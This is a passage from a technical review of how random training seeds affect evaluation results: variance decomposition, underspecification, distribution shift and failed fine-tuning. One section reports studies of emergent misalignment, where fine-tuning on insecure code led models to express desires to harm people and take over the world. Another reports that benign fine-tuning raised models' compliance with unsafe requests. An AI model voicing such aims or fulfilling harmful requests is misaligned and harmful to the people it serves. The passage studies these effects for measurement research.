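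More data did not always reduce the seed spread. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clear recordings increased it by 37%, while adding harder recordings to reach 960 hours reduced the seed's influence on most of the fairness measures. Variety may matter more than quantity, although a direct test of the two was inconclusive.

The usual error bars would have missed most of this variation. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, results from the six seeds spanned 4.68 points, while the 95% interval calculated from one run's test recordings was 1.76 points wide. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of reasoning in a language with little training data, also estimates training variation at about twice the sampling error.

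Other recent studies found little spread, or a spread that was small beside the effect they were measuring:

- *Is Human-Readable Text Necessary for Effective LLM Fine-Tuning?* (2026) gives standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.8 points over three runs of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. These figures are for a baseline trained on random numbers in place of text, which had little to teach the models.
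- In *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a 7-billion-weight model for images and text had spreads of 0.1 to 1.1 points over three seeds. The seed changed the initial weights but, because of an oversight in the code, not the example order, so the paper treats the figures as a lower bound. In BERT, fixing the order barely reduced the variation, so the true spread may not be much larger.
- *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (2026) measures how fine-tuning shifts social bias inside a Llama model. The spread over three seeds was 0.013 for one training set and 0.024 for another, while the two sets' averages were 0.38 apart. A single run of each would have been enough to tell them apart.

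The spread can also vary widely within one study. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) trained three models towards political positions using five methods, with three seeds. On topics covered in training, the typical spread in a score for agreement with Democratic positions ranged from 0.012 to 0.076, depending on the model and the method.

In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI agents designed training for Qwen3-4B-Base, and most spreads across three seeds on general benchmarks were between 1 and 3 points. On coding, however, the model trained by OpenAI's agent Codex scored 63.9 ± 6.9, compared with 65.0 before training. With that much variation, three runs are too few to tell whether the training helped or hurt.

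### Emergent misalignment on two seeds

Tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as people intend, can be even further from the training task than HANS is from MNLI. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. The model's answers to questions unrelated to programming then expressed a willingness to harm people and a desire to take over the world, although the training data contained no such statements.

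In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) tested how reliably this happens in 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion weights. For each model and seed, they trained one copy on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, including "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A separate model rated every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 means fully aligned. The effect is the secure copy's average minus the insecure copy's, so a positive number means the insecure copy was rated less aligned. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least that large if the two copies behaved alike, and they count an effect as significant when p is below 0.05.

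| Model | Weights | Effect, seed 100 | Effect, seed 200 | Insecure copy significantly worse on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | +3.06 (p < 0.001) | +4.42 (p < 0.001) | both seeds |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | +1.02 (p < 0.001) | +1.21 (p < 0.001) | both seeds |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | +0.99 (p = 0.051) | +2.06 (p < 0.001) | one seed |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | +1.34 (p = 0.205) | +2.29 (p = 0.010) | one seed |
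| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | +0.34 (p = 0.192) | +1.00 (p < 0.001) | one seed |
| Seven others | 4 to 120 billion | | | neither |

(Of the seven others, Llama-3.1-8B has a result for only one seed. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct had a significant effect in the opposite direction on seed 200, with p = 0.038.)

It is tempting to conclude that in three models the seed decides whether emergent misalignment occurs. But an effect can be significant on one seed and not on the other without any real difference between the seeds. For Llama-3.1-70B, p = 0.051 means that the effect of 0.99 is 1.95 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about 0.51. If the second effect has a similar standard error, the difference between the two, 1.07, has a standard error of √2 × 0.51, or 0.72. The difference is then only 1.5 standard errors, and p is about 0.14. The same calculation finds no significant difference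 between seeds in the other two models either. (It treats the errors on the two seeds as independent. Both used the same 240 prompts, so a comparison prompt by prompt would be more sensitive and might find a difference.)

The labels in the last column are therefore a poor guide to how much the seed matters. Among the five models listed individually, DeepSeek-V3.1 has the largest gap between seeds, 1.36, yet it is labeled consistent because both effects are far from zero. The clearest sign of a seed difference comes from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of the seven models without the effect. It had +0.33 on one seed and −0.37 on the other, a gap of 2.8 standard errors (p of about 0.005). With 11 models to compare, chance would produce at least one result that extreme about 5% of the time, so this too is modest evidence.

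All the p-values in the table come from variation among the completions, so they don't account for how much the result would change if the team retrained both copies. Two seeds give only a very crude estimate of that change.

This limits what we can say about which models are vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the effect grows with model size, with a correlation of 0.67 across 13 models including GPT-4o, though the relationship depends on the few models above 200 billion weights. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relation with size in eight open models trained on 13 datasets. It used one seed for each of the 104 model-dataset pairs, and it notes that its error bars leave out variation between training runs. The two studies may disagree because they used different models and data, or because of seed noise. Superficial features of the data also matter. Rao, Gong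 and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, saw a misaligned model recover almost at once when trained on good advice, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared after they matched the lengths of the good and bad answers.

### Harmful answers after harmless training

Even harmless training data can weaken a model's safeguards. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on Alpaca and Dolly, two general collections of instructions and answers, with safety-related questions left out. They used five seeds for each combination of model and data. The harmfulness score is the share of 440 unsafe requests that a model fulfilled.

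Fine-tuning raised this score substantially in every case, but the increase varied by seed. The variation was largest for Llama trained on Dolly for four passes, where the score ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across the five seeds.

Some of that range comes from sampling, because the models chose their words partly at random. With 440 requests and a score near 0.78, sampling each answer independently could produce a standard deviation of at most 2 points, so five results would have an expected range of less than 5 points. The observed range is 9 points, which suggests that training contributed too, although the range is partly inflated by selection because it is the widest among many settings.

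Ordinary fine-tuning made these two models less safe regardless of the seed, but a comparison of two safeguards might well depend on it. If one safeguard led to a score of 0.75 and another to 0.80 in a single run each, the difference would be well within the range that Fraser and colleagues saw across runs of the same fine-tuning recipe.

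## Why does a large test set not average the spread away?

BERT's spread across seeds was about six times larger on HANS than on the MNLI test, even though HANS has three times as many examples. More examples steady the average only if the changes from seed to seed cancel out, with the model gaining about as many correct answers as it loses. If a new seed makes the model right on hundreds of similar examples at once, the average rises, however large the test set is.

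### Splitting the variance

In their study of eight models and fifteen NLI test sets, Zhou and colleagues separated these two cases with a standard identity. Take a test of N examples, and let Cᵢ be 1 in runs where the model gets example i right and 0 in the others. A run's accuracy is the average of the N values. The variance of a sum equals the sum of the individual variances plus twice the covariance of every pair, so

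Var(Acc) = (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ) + (2/N²) Σ Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ),

where the second sum runs over all pairs with i < j. The test examples stay fixed here, and only the seed varies. If a share pᵢ of runs get example i right, then Var(Cᵢ) = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). This is zero for an example that every run gets right, or that every run gets wrong, and at most 0.25. The covariance of two examples is the share of runs that get both right, minus the share pᵢpⱼ expected if the two were independent.

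Let v be the average of the N variances and c the average covariance over the N(N − 1)/2 pairs. Then

Var(Acc) = (1/N²) × [Nv + N(N − 1)c].

Writing ρ for the ratio c/v, which is a kind of average correlation between examples, gives

Var(Acc) = (v/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

As the test gets longer, the factor v/N shrinks, but if ρ is positive, the bracket grows almost in proportion to N. The variance therefore levels off at ρv instead of falling to zero.

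If each example is right in 80% of runs, then v = 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With 10,000 independent examples, the seed spread is √(0.16/10,000) = 0.004, or 0.4 points. With ρ = 0.01, the bracket is 1 + 9,999 × 0.01, or about 101, and its square root multiplies the spread by about ten, to 4 points.

| Examples in the test | Seed spread if ρ = 0 | Seed spread if ρ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.0 points | 5.6 points |
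| 10,000 | 0.4 points | 4.0 points |
| 1,000,000 | 0.04 points | 4.0 points |

A correlation of 0.01 is too small to notice in a single pair. Two of these examples would both be right in 64% of runs if they were independent, and in 64.16% if ρ = 0.01. But 10,000 examples form about 50 million pairs, and their small covariances add up in the variance of the test accuracy.

The usual formula for a standard error has no term for noise that all the answers share. Wang divides a model's noise by the square root of the number of questions, with a separate random draw for each question. That suits generation noise, because a model picks its words afresh for every answer. But a training seed affects all the answers at once, so training noise would average out in the same way only if a team trained a new model for every question.

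### BERT's two parts

Zhou and colleagues estimated both parts from their ten runs of BERT-base. The table gives the square root of each part, in percentage points. These figures combine as squares, so for MNLI, 0.18² + 0.16² is about 0.24². The last column, calculated from the others, is the number of independent examples that would produce the same spread if each were as changeable as the real ones.

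| Test set | Examples | Seed spread | Single-example part | Covariance part | Equivalent independent examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 9,815 | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 5,500 |
| Stress test, spelling | 8,243 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 5,100 |
| EQUATE, natural | 1,384 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 1,100 |
| Break NLI | 8,193 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.36 | 800 |
| Stress test, word overlap | 9,815 | 0.90 | 0.19 | 0.88 | 440 |
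| HANS | 30,000 | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 | 130 |
| Stress test, numerical | 7,596 | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 | 60 |

Covariance accounts for a little under half of the variance on MNLI and more than 99% of it on HANS. The single-example part is smaller on HANS, but only because HANS has more examples. Squaring that part and multiplying by N gives v, which is about 0.03 on both tests, so a typical answer is about as likely to change with the seed on MNLI as on HANS. The changes are much more correlated on HANS, where ρ is about 0.008, roughly a hundred times its value of 0.00008 on MNLI.

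Most of HANS is therefore redundant for measuring seed effects. Using a random 1,000 of its 30,000 examples would raise the single-example part to 0.55 points, but the total spread only from 1.5 to 1.6 points. Generating another 30,000 sentences from the same templates would leave the total spread at 1.5.

On SNLI, the estimated covariance was slightly negative, which would mean that a gain on one example tended to go with a loss on another. With only ten runs, an estimate can easily be negative when the true covariance is close to zero.

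### How templates tie examples together

The 1,000 examples from one HANS template differ only in their words, and McCoy and colleagues chose those words to be interchangeable. In their core vocabulary, every noun is a plausible subject of every verb, so a model can't get the answer from which event is more likely. This makes the test a cleaner measure of syntax, but it also removes most of what could make a model treat two examples differently. If one seed produces a model that is slightly more sensitive to word order, that model can improve on hundreds of subject-object swaps at once.

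Across the 100 BERT runs, accuracy on subject-object swaps averaged 19%, with a seed spread of 17 points. That average means v is at most 0.19 × 0.81, or 0.154, so a spread of 17 points requires an average correlation of at least 0.19 within the template. The average correlation across HANS as a whole is much lower because most pairs of examples come from different templates and BERT's accuracy on many templates hardly varies between seeds.

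Zhou and colleagues looked for the same pattern by plotting how BERT's predictions on pairs of examples correlated during training. On MNLI, the correlations were uniformly low. On HANS, whose examples are ordered by template, the plot had sharp-edged blocks of high correlation.

They also print the pair of HANS examples with the largest covariance, 0.278:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
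|---|---|---|
| Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited. | The author encouraged the lawyer. | entailment |
| The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager. | The senators supported the manager. | not entailment |

They attribute the covariance to similar syntax and vocabulary, since both hypotheses repeat a clause of the premise. But the two examples can't share a template, because every HANS template has a single correct label. The clause shortcut doesn't explain the covariance either, since a model that accepted every repeated clause would get one example right and the other wrong.

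The number is also weaker evidence than it looks. It is the highest value that ten runs can produce, and it means that BERT got both examples right in five runs and both wrong in the other five. Two unrelated examples that are each right in five of ten runs will match perfectly about once in 252 cases, and HANS contains about 450 million pairs, so a perfect match could easily arise by chance. The blocks in the plot and the total covariance are much better evidence than any one pair.

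Near-copies have a similar effect in reading comprehension. In one of the two challenge sets with distracting sentences, the same passage and question can appear twice with slightly different distractors. BERT's covariance part was 0.43 points on that set and 0.13 on the other.

Templates also increase item sampling error, which is a separate problem. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a test of maintenance advice for industrial equipment, generates about 45 questions from each rule. A model that gets one of them right usually gets the others right too (the correlation is about 0.9). With 45 in place of N, the bracket in the formula is about 40, so the test is about as precise as one with 130 independent questions. For a model with 75% accuracy, the 95% interval widens from ±1.2 to ±7.5 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a general formula for such clustered questions. These corrections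 use the answers of a single trained model, so they leave out the variation between seeds.

### A better model or a lucky test score?

A seed that raises a test score may have produced a better model, or one that happens to do well on those particular examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, separates the two by distinguishing a model's error rate on a test set from its error rate on the underlying distribution, the unlimited supply of examples from which the test set is a sample. Jordan proves that the variance of the second across seeds equals the average covariance between two randomly drawn examples. Over all possible test sets of size N,

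expected test-set variance = (1 − 1/N) × distribution variance + (1/N) × average single-example variance.

The variance on a test set therefore overestimates the real differences between models, on average. Subtracting the single-example part corrects for this:

estimated distribution variance = N/(N − 1) × [Var(Acc) − (1/N²) Σ Var(Cᵢ)].

Jordan shows that this estimate is unbiased. When there are few runs, both variances need to be calculated by dividing by one less than the number of runs. The estimate equals the covariance part that Zhou and colleagues calculated, apart from a factor of N/(N − 1), which is almost exactly 1 for a large test. Their figures of 0.16 points for MNLI and 1.51 for HANS therefore estimate the spread that would remain on an infinitely large test of the same kind. For HANS, that means a test with more sentences from the same 30 templates, and a test built from other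 templates could have a different spread.

For the main experiments, Jordan trained an image classifier from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, 60,000 times at each of several training lengths. After 64 passes through the data, the seed spread on the 10,000 test pictures was 0.149 points. Fully independent errors would have produced 0.145. The estimated spread on the underlying distribution was only 0.033, so nearly all of the observed variation came from which pictures happened to be in the test set. Jordan confirmed this by splitting the test set in half. The quarter of runs that scored highest on one half were only 0.02 points better than average on the other.

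Training has to come close to convergence for this to hold. After only four passes through the training data, the test-set spread was 0.56 points and the estimated distribution spread was 0.52, so some of those models really were better than others. In *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024), a much faster training method needed no more than 20 passes to reach the stable regime. Across 10,000 runs at each of several settings, the distribution variance was at most a fifth of the test-set variance.

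The raw spread can rise only slightly even when the part that matters, the variance in accuracy on the underlying distribution, rises a lot. When Jordan doubled the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights, the test-set spread on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 points, but the estimated distribution variance rose fivefold.

Differences in test scores between fine-tuned language models trained with different seeds can be mostly real or mostly noise from the finite test set. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases, and tested them on 1,725 examples from the same source. BERT-base had a test-set spread of 0.80 points and an estimated distribution spread of 0.21, while BERT-large had spreads of 2.24 and 2.08. Training many copies and keeping the best, as Dodge and colleagues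 did, would therefore have found BERT-large models that were really better, but mostly lucky scores for BERT-base. The 15% of BERT-base seeds with the highest validation scores beat the average on the test set by only 0.09 points.

Covariance can be large even without any distribution shift. For example, the test accuracy of fine-tuned BERT-large varied by more than 15 points between runs, and a bad run gets many examples wrong together.

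### Predicting the variance from the error rate

For some classifiers, Jordan can predict the test-set variance without repeating the training. The prediction assumes class-wise calibration, a property that *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) found to hold approximately for neural networks. Under class-wise calibration, about 30% of the pictures that 30% of runs label "cat" are cats, and the same holds for every other percentage and label.

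With two labels, the formula takes only a few steps. Consider the examples that a share q of runs label positive. The variance of each answer across runs is q(1 − q). By calibration, a share q of these examples really are positive. A run makes a mistake by answering "positive" when the truth is negative, which has probability q(1 − q), or by doing the reverse, which has the same probability. The error rate is then 2q(1 − q), exactly twice the variance. Averaging over all values of q makes v half the overall error rate, and if the distribution variance is negligible,

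Var(Acc) ≈ error/(2N).

Jordan tested this formula on the 511 two-label tasks that can be made by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups, and it predicted the spread almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). With k > 2 labels, calibration implies only a lower bound on the variance, error/(kN).

HANS has two labels, so the formula can be tried there too. BERT's error rate was about 0.38 on 30,000 examples. The formula predicts a variance of 0.38/60,000, which corresponds to a spread of 0.25 points. The observed spread was 1.51 points, six times as large.

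The formula makes two assumptions that fail on HANS. It assumes that the distribution variance is negligible, but there it accounts for nearly all of the variance between runs. It also assumes that the runs are calibrated. Each run gets 38% of HANS examples wrong, so calibrated runs would disagree with each other on 38% of them, and v would be 0.19. The measured v of about 0.03 implies that two runs disagree on only about 6%. Most of their mistakes are shared, as on the passive sentences that nearly every run gets wrong. The formula therefore overestimates the single-example part of the spread (0.25 points instead of 0.10) and leaves out the covariance.

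Fine-tuned BERT is not well calibrated in this sense even on MNLI. McCoy and colleagues found that two runs disagreed on 6.9% of examples, while each was wrong on about 16%. A likely reason is that all the runs started from the same pretrained model and so inherited the same weaknesses, whereas Jordan's CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights. The gap between the disagreement rate and the error rate is far greater on HANS.

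Studies of image classifiers also find that calibration gets worse under distribution shift. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and found them much less well calibrated on a test set that included images from another source. Calibration was also worst where the networks disagreed most, even without a shift. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports a large increase in calibration error on two shifted test sets.

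The 2021 study that introduced the property also measured the effect of seeds, without any distribution shift. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, networks trained on different samples of 10,000 images had an error rate of 68.2% and disagreed on 69.8% of the test images, close to what calibration predicts. Networks that differed only in the seed, which set the order of their training examples, had almost the same error rate, 67.9%, but disagreed on only 58.8% of the test images because they shared more of their mistakes.

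### Why a shift adds variance

Jordan trained 1,000 image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and tested them all on five test sets to isolate the effect of a shift. The table gives the estimated spread between models on the distribution behind each test set, after removing the part that comes from single examples.

| Test set | Content | Distribution spread (points) |
|---|---|---|
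| ImageNet | standard validation photographs | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2 | new photographs chosen to match ImageNet | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | objects in less typical settings | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R | paintings, cartoons and sculptures | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | sketches | 0.257 |

The spread on sketches is more than seven times that on the standard set, but much smaller than the 1.51 points on HANS. Among 50 runs, the best and worst would typically differ by just over one point on sketches. A model's accuracy on sketches was almost unrelated to its accuracy on ObjectNet (R² = 0.001), so the better runs on sketches were not better in general.

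Jordan leaves the cause of this extra variance unexplained, writing that why it happens "is unknown", but an appendix connects it to a theorem by Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024), in *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*. The theorem concerns logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each input feature by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose that the training inputs vary only in some directions of the space of possible inputs. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights only in those directions, and in every other direction the weights keep their initial values. The trained weights are

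ŵ = w* + (the part of the initial weights perpendicular to all the training inputs),

where w* depends only on the training data. On inputs like the training data, every run behaves identically. On inputs that point in a new direction, the result also depends on the initial weights.

If a feature is always zero in training, its weight keeps its random initial value. If that feature equals one throughout a new test set, the same random value enters the model's score for every example, so many answers can change together from seed to seed. This would produce covariance between examples as well as variance.

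*Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) reaches a related result for a simplified model of neural networks, in which the variance between runs grows as the test inputs move further from the training inputs. Both theories fit the ImageNet results. Jordan takes the difference between ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-Sketch as evidence that the theorem is directly true of neural networks, which is a strong conclusion given that other explanations would also fit that difference.

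Neither theory fully explains the spread for fine-tuned BERT. Distance from the training data doesn't predict the spread well, since BERT's scores on SICK were low but steady. In the theorem, the variation comes from the initial weights, but in the experiments by Dodge and colleagues, runs with identical initial weights varied almost as much as the rest. HANS is built from common words and simple sentences, so its difficulty comes less from unfamiliar inputs than from underspecification, meaning that MNLI does little to favor the correct rule over a shortcut.

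## Why does training leave out-of-distribution behaviour to chance?

Training adjusts a model until it gets the training examples right. If several rules fit those examples about equally well, the data don't determine which one the model will use on new kinds of input, so the outcome can depend on small random differences between runs.

### A toy task

Imagine a two-label task with a correct rule and a shortcut. The two give the same answer on 99% of the training examples and opposite answers on the other 1%. On the OOD test they give opposite answers to every question. A model may mix them, so let w be the share of conflicting examples on which it follows the correct rule. Its accuracy is then

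in-distribution: 0.99 + 0.01w
out-of-distribution: w

| w | In-distribution accuracy | OOD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 99.3% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 99.5% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 99.7% | 70% |

If w has a standard deviation of 0.2 across seeds, the seed spread is 0.2 points on the in-distribution test and 20 points on the OOD test. Every OOD answer depends on the same w, so the answers change together from seed to seed. Because of this covariance between examples, even a large test set does not average out the spread.

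Training pushes w towards 1 only weakly, because just one example in a hundred favours the correct rule. A large network can also memorise those exceptions one by one and still use the shortcut on new examples.

MNLI is even more lopsided, since only 0.07% of its training pairs break the word-overlap rule. At that rate, six or seven of the 9,815 test examples would break it. McCoy and colleagues saw accuracy range from 5% to 55% in the HANS category where the shortcut fails. An improvement that large on the six or seven MNLI examples would add about three correct answers, or 0.03 percentage points, which is far less than BERT's seed spread on MNLI.

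### Underspecified training

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. Their simplest example is an epidemic model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A growth rate of 0.1 per day fits both β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2. But the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infectious at the peak with the first pair of values, and about 1.5% with the second. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, its forecast depended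 on the arbitrary starting value of D.

They distinguish this from cases where a shortcut improves accuracy on the training source. For example, doctors sometimes mark suspicious skin lesions with ink, and the ink may reflect information that isn't in the photograph. The most accurate model for such photographs would use the ink, so every run should learn to use it. Variation between runs is therefore a sign of underspecification. A lack of variation doesn't rule it out, because something other than the data, such as the pretrained weights, may lead every run to the same rule. All 100 of McCoy and colleagues' BERT models failed on passive sentences.

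To show that variation on an OOD test reflects real differences between models, D'Amour and colleagues check that it is large, that in-distribution scores don't predict it, and that it is systematic. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. The seed spread in accuracy was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated ones. For 30 fine-tuned copies of a larger pretrained network, it was 0.1 points on ordinary photographs and 1.9 on low-contrast ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs did not reliably predict accuracy on any of the corrupted versions they examined.

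They also tested BERT-large for a gender shortcut. They pretrained it five times and fine-tuned each copy with 20 seeds to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 models did about equally well on the ordinary test, where their correlation with human ratings stayed between 0.87 and 0.90, but they relied on gender to very different degrees. The researchers measured this by checking whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a woman is walking" or to "a man is walking", and did the same for other professions. Across professions, the correlation between this preference and the real share of women in the job ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the run.

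### Runs that commit to one rule

The models in those experiments differed by degrees, but in some tasks a run can follow one rule completely. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models from scratch on one such task, turning statements into questions. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model can find the verb to move by taking the first auxiliary verb (the linear rule) or the auxiliary of the main clause (the correct rule), and both give "does". In "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions all fitted both rules, while the OOD questions all fitted only the correct one. A model that always uses the correct rule therefore scores 100% on the OOD test, and one that always uses the linear rule scores 0%.

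All 50 runs scored 100% in-distribution. The training data also included statements that the model only had to copy, and these strongly affected which rule it learned for questions. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing" above, none of the 50 runs learned the correct rule. When nearly all of them did, most runs learned it. With some mixtures, such as 10% of statements with the clause at the end, the result depended on the seed. Runs that stabilised finished at either 100% or 0% on the OOD test, while the others kept swinging between high and low OOD accuracy during training. Training loss and in-distribution accuracy did not reveal these differences.

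Older networks varied widely on a similar task. In *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), first-word accuracy on the generalisation set ranged from 17% to 90% across copies of one network that differed only in their seed.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the question task with 80 seeds per setting. When 90% of the copied statements favoured the correct rule, most six-layer models scored 100% on the OOD test, but some scored 0%. The three-layer models formed a single cluster around 70%. Each larger model applied a rule more consistently, so the larger models differed more from one another. Their two clusters also appeared in the loss, which varies continuously, so the split was not an artefact of marking answers right or wrong. Small models trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits split similarly when tested on 40-digit numbers.

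A mean and a standard deviation describe results badly when runs fall into two clusters. If 80% of runs score 100% and the rest score 0%, the mean is 80% and the standard deviation is 40 points, but no run scores near 80%. Three runs would all land in the same cluster 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), and the method would then appear not to vary between seeds.

Pretrained vision models show hints of the same split. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned models to decide whether two objects in a picture are the same. They trained one, a vision transformer, on squiggles and tested it on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs of objects. Most of its five runs scored nearly 100% on all three OOD tests, but one scored much lower on all three. For another network, trained on the characters,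 two of five runs did much worse than the others. A run that does badly on three different tests probably didn't learn a general rule for sameness. But five runs are too few to establish that there are two clusters, and only these two of the eight combinations of network and training set had such a gap on every OOD test.

### Separate regions of weight space

BERT's scores on HANS don't split so neatly, but there is evidence that its runs end in different places. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined the same 100 models that McCoy and colleagues had trained. For two models with weights θ_A and θ_B, they computed the loss on MNLI examples at points along the straight line between them,

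θ = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B, with α from 0 to 1.

If the loss stays low along the whole line between the two models, they lie in the same basin, a connected region of good solutions. If the loss rises along the way, a barrier separates them. Juneja and colleagues measured the largest barrier on any stretch of the line for every pair of models, then sorted the models into two groups with a clustering algorithm. The table gives each group's mean accuracy and spread across seeds.

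| Test | Larger group (88 models) | Smaller group (12 models) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.4% ± 0.2 | 83.9% ± 0.2 |
| HANS, word overlap, shortcut fails | 30.1% ± 11.0 | 9.6% ± 3.3 |

The sorting used no HANS data, so the difference on HANS is good evidence that the groups generalise differently. Juneja and colleagues conclude that the smaller group largely treats a sentence as an unordered set of words. The larger group is more sensitive to sentence structure but more prone to the clause shortcut, so neither group has learned the correct rule.

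However, the 20.5-point gap between the two groups explains only about 29% of the variance (0.88 × 0.12 × 20.5², or about 44, out of about 152). The other 71% comes from differences within the groups, almost all of it within the larger one. So on HANS, BERT is more like the toy model with a varying w than like the question-forming models that follow one rule or the other.

The pattern is also weaker on other tasks and models. On a duplicate-question recognition task, BERT models again formed two groups, but the groups' average F1 scores on a challenge set were only 1.2 points apart (43.6 and 42.4). On a grammar task, 47 of 48 models shared a basin, and the one outside it had the best OOD score. RoBERTa, which has the same design as BERT but was pretrained for longer, showed no clear groups on MNLI.

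The forum post *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* suggests this may be because longer pretraining makes one set of features stand out as the most useful, so every fine-tuning run adopts it. The post predicts that large language models will behave more like BERT, because their pretraining stops long before they have learned all they can from the data. This is untested speculation, and sharing a basin would not guarantee stable scores. On the numerical stress test, RoBERTa-large's scores varied even more than BERT-base's.

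### Failed training as a rival explanation

Some runs do badly simply because the training itself failed. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow studied such failures in *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (2020), using BERT-large on small tasks from the GLUE collection. In failed runs on RTE, the training loss stayed near ln 2 (about 0.69), the loss of a model that gives each of two labels a probability of one half. In a failed run that they examined closely, the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the weights, almost vanished in the lower layers, so the model never learned the task.

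Fine-tuning runs failed mostly because they had too few training steps, and partly because the adjustments at the start were too large. Researchers had often blamed small training sets. Mosbach and colleagues tested this by cutting three training sets to 1,000 examples each. Many more runs failed with three passes through the smaller sets, but almost none failed when trained for as many steps as on the full set.

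With a better training recipe, RTE scores still had a spread of 2.7 points across seeds. Mosbach and colleagues attribute such remaining variation to differences in generalisation, since models with the same training loss scored differently. But they tested on only 278 RTE questions. Independent changes in the answers could produce a spread of up to 2.8 points on a test that small, so the 2.7-point spread doesn't show that some runs had learned a better rule.

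Failed training cannot explain the spread on HANS. Mosbach and colleagues saw no such instability in BERT-base, the version that McCoy and colleagues used. All of McCoy and colleagues' 100 models scored at least 83.6% on MNLI, where guessing would get about a third right. Guessing gives 50% on HANS, so a score of 5% in one category means the model was consistently applying a wrong rule.

Neither two clusters of scores nor a barrier in weight space is enough to show that runs learned different rules. The clusters may only separate failed runs from successful ones, as they did for BERT-large on RTE and MRPC in experiments by Dodge and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues also found two clusters in a current language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, after resetting part of it and training it further. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, one cluster scored near 0% and the other at least 25%, the level of random guessing.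 The low-scoring runs had failed to learn the required answer format, rather than learning a different rule. A barrier can also lie between a failed run and a successful one, as Mosbach and colleagues found.

The table lists what to check instead.

| Check | Failed training | A different rule |
|---|---|---|
| Final training loss | close to that of guessing | about as low as in other runs |
| In-distribution accuracy | poor | normal |
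| OOD errors | one constant answer, or no pattern | a pattern, sometimes far below chance |
| Better training settings | usually cure it | may leave it unchanged |

The last check is the weakest, because new settings can also change which rule a model learns. More training does not always change the rule. On the duplicate-question task, Juneja and colleagues found that models near the boundary between the two groups sometimes crossed it late in training, while models near the centre of a group moved further in.

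The smaller group of BERT models is a borderline case. It scored half a point lower on MNLI, about twice the usual seed spread, so its models may have trained slightly less well. But they tended to do better than the others on examples where the clause shortcut fails, which is hard to explain if they were just worse.

### Initial weights or example order?

Dodge and colleagues found that fixing either the initial weights or the example order barely reduced the variation in BERT-large's scores on in-distribution tests. Their squared standard deviations give a rough upper limit on the share of the variance that each factor explains by itself.

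| Task | Training examples | Initial weights | Example order |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 9% | 6% |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 10% | 6% |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 21% | 12% |
| SST | 67,000 | 0% | 27% |

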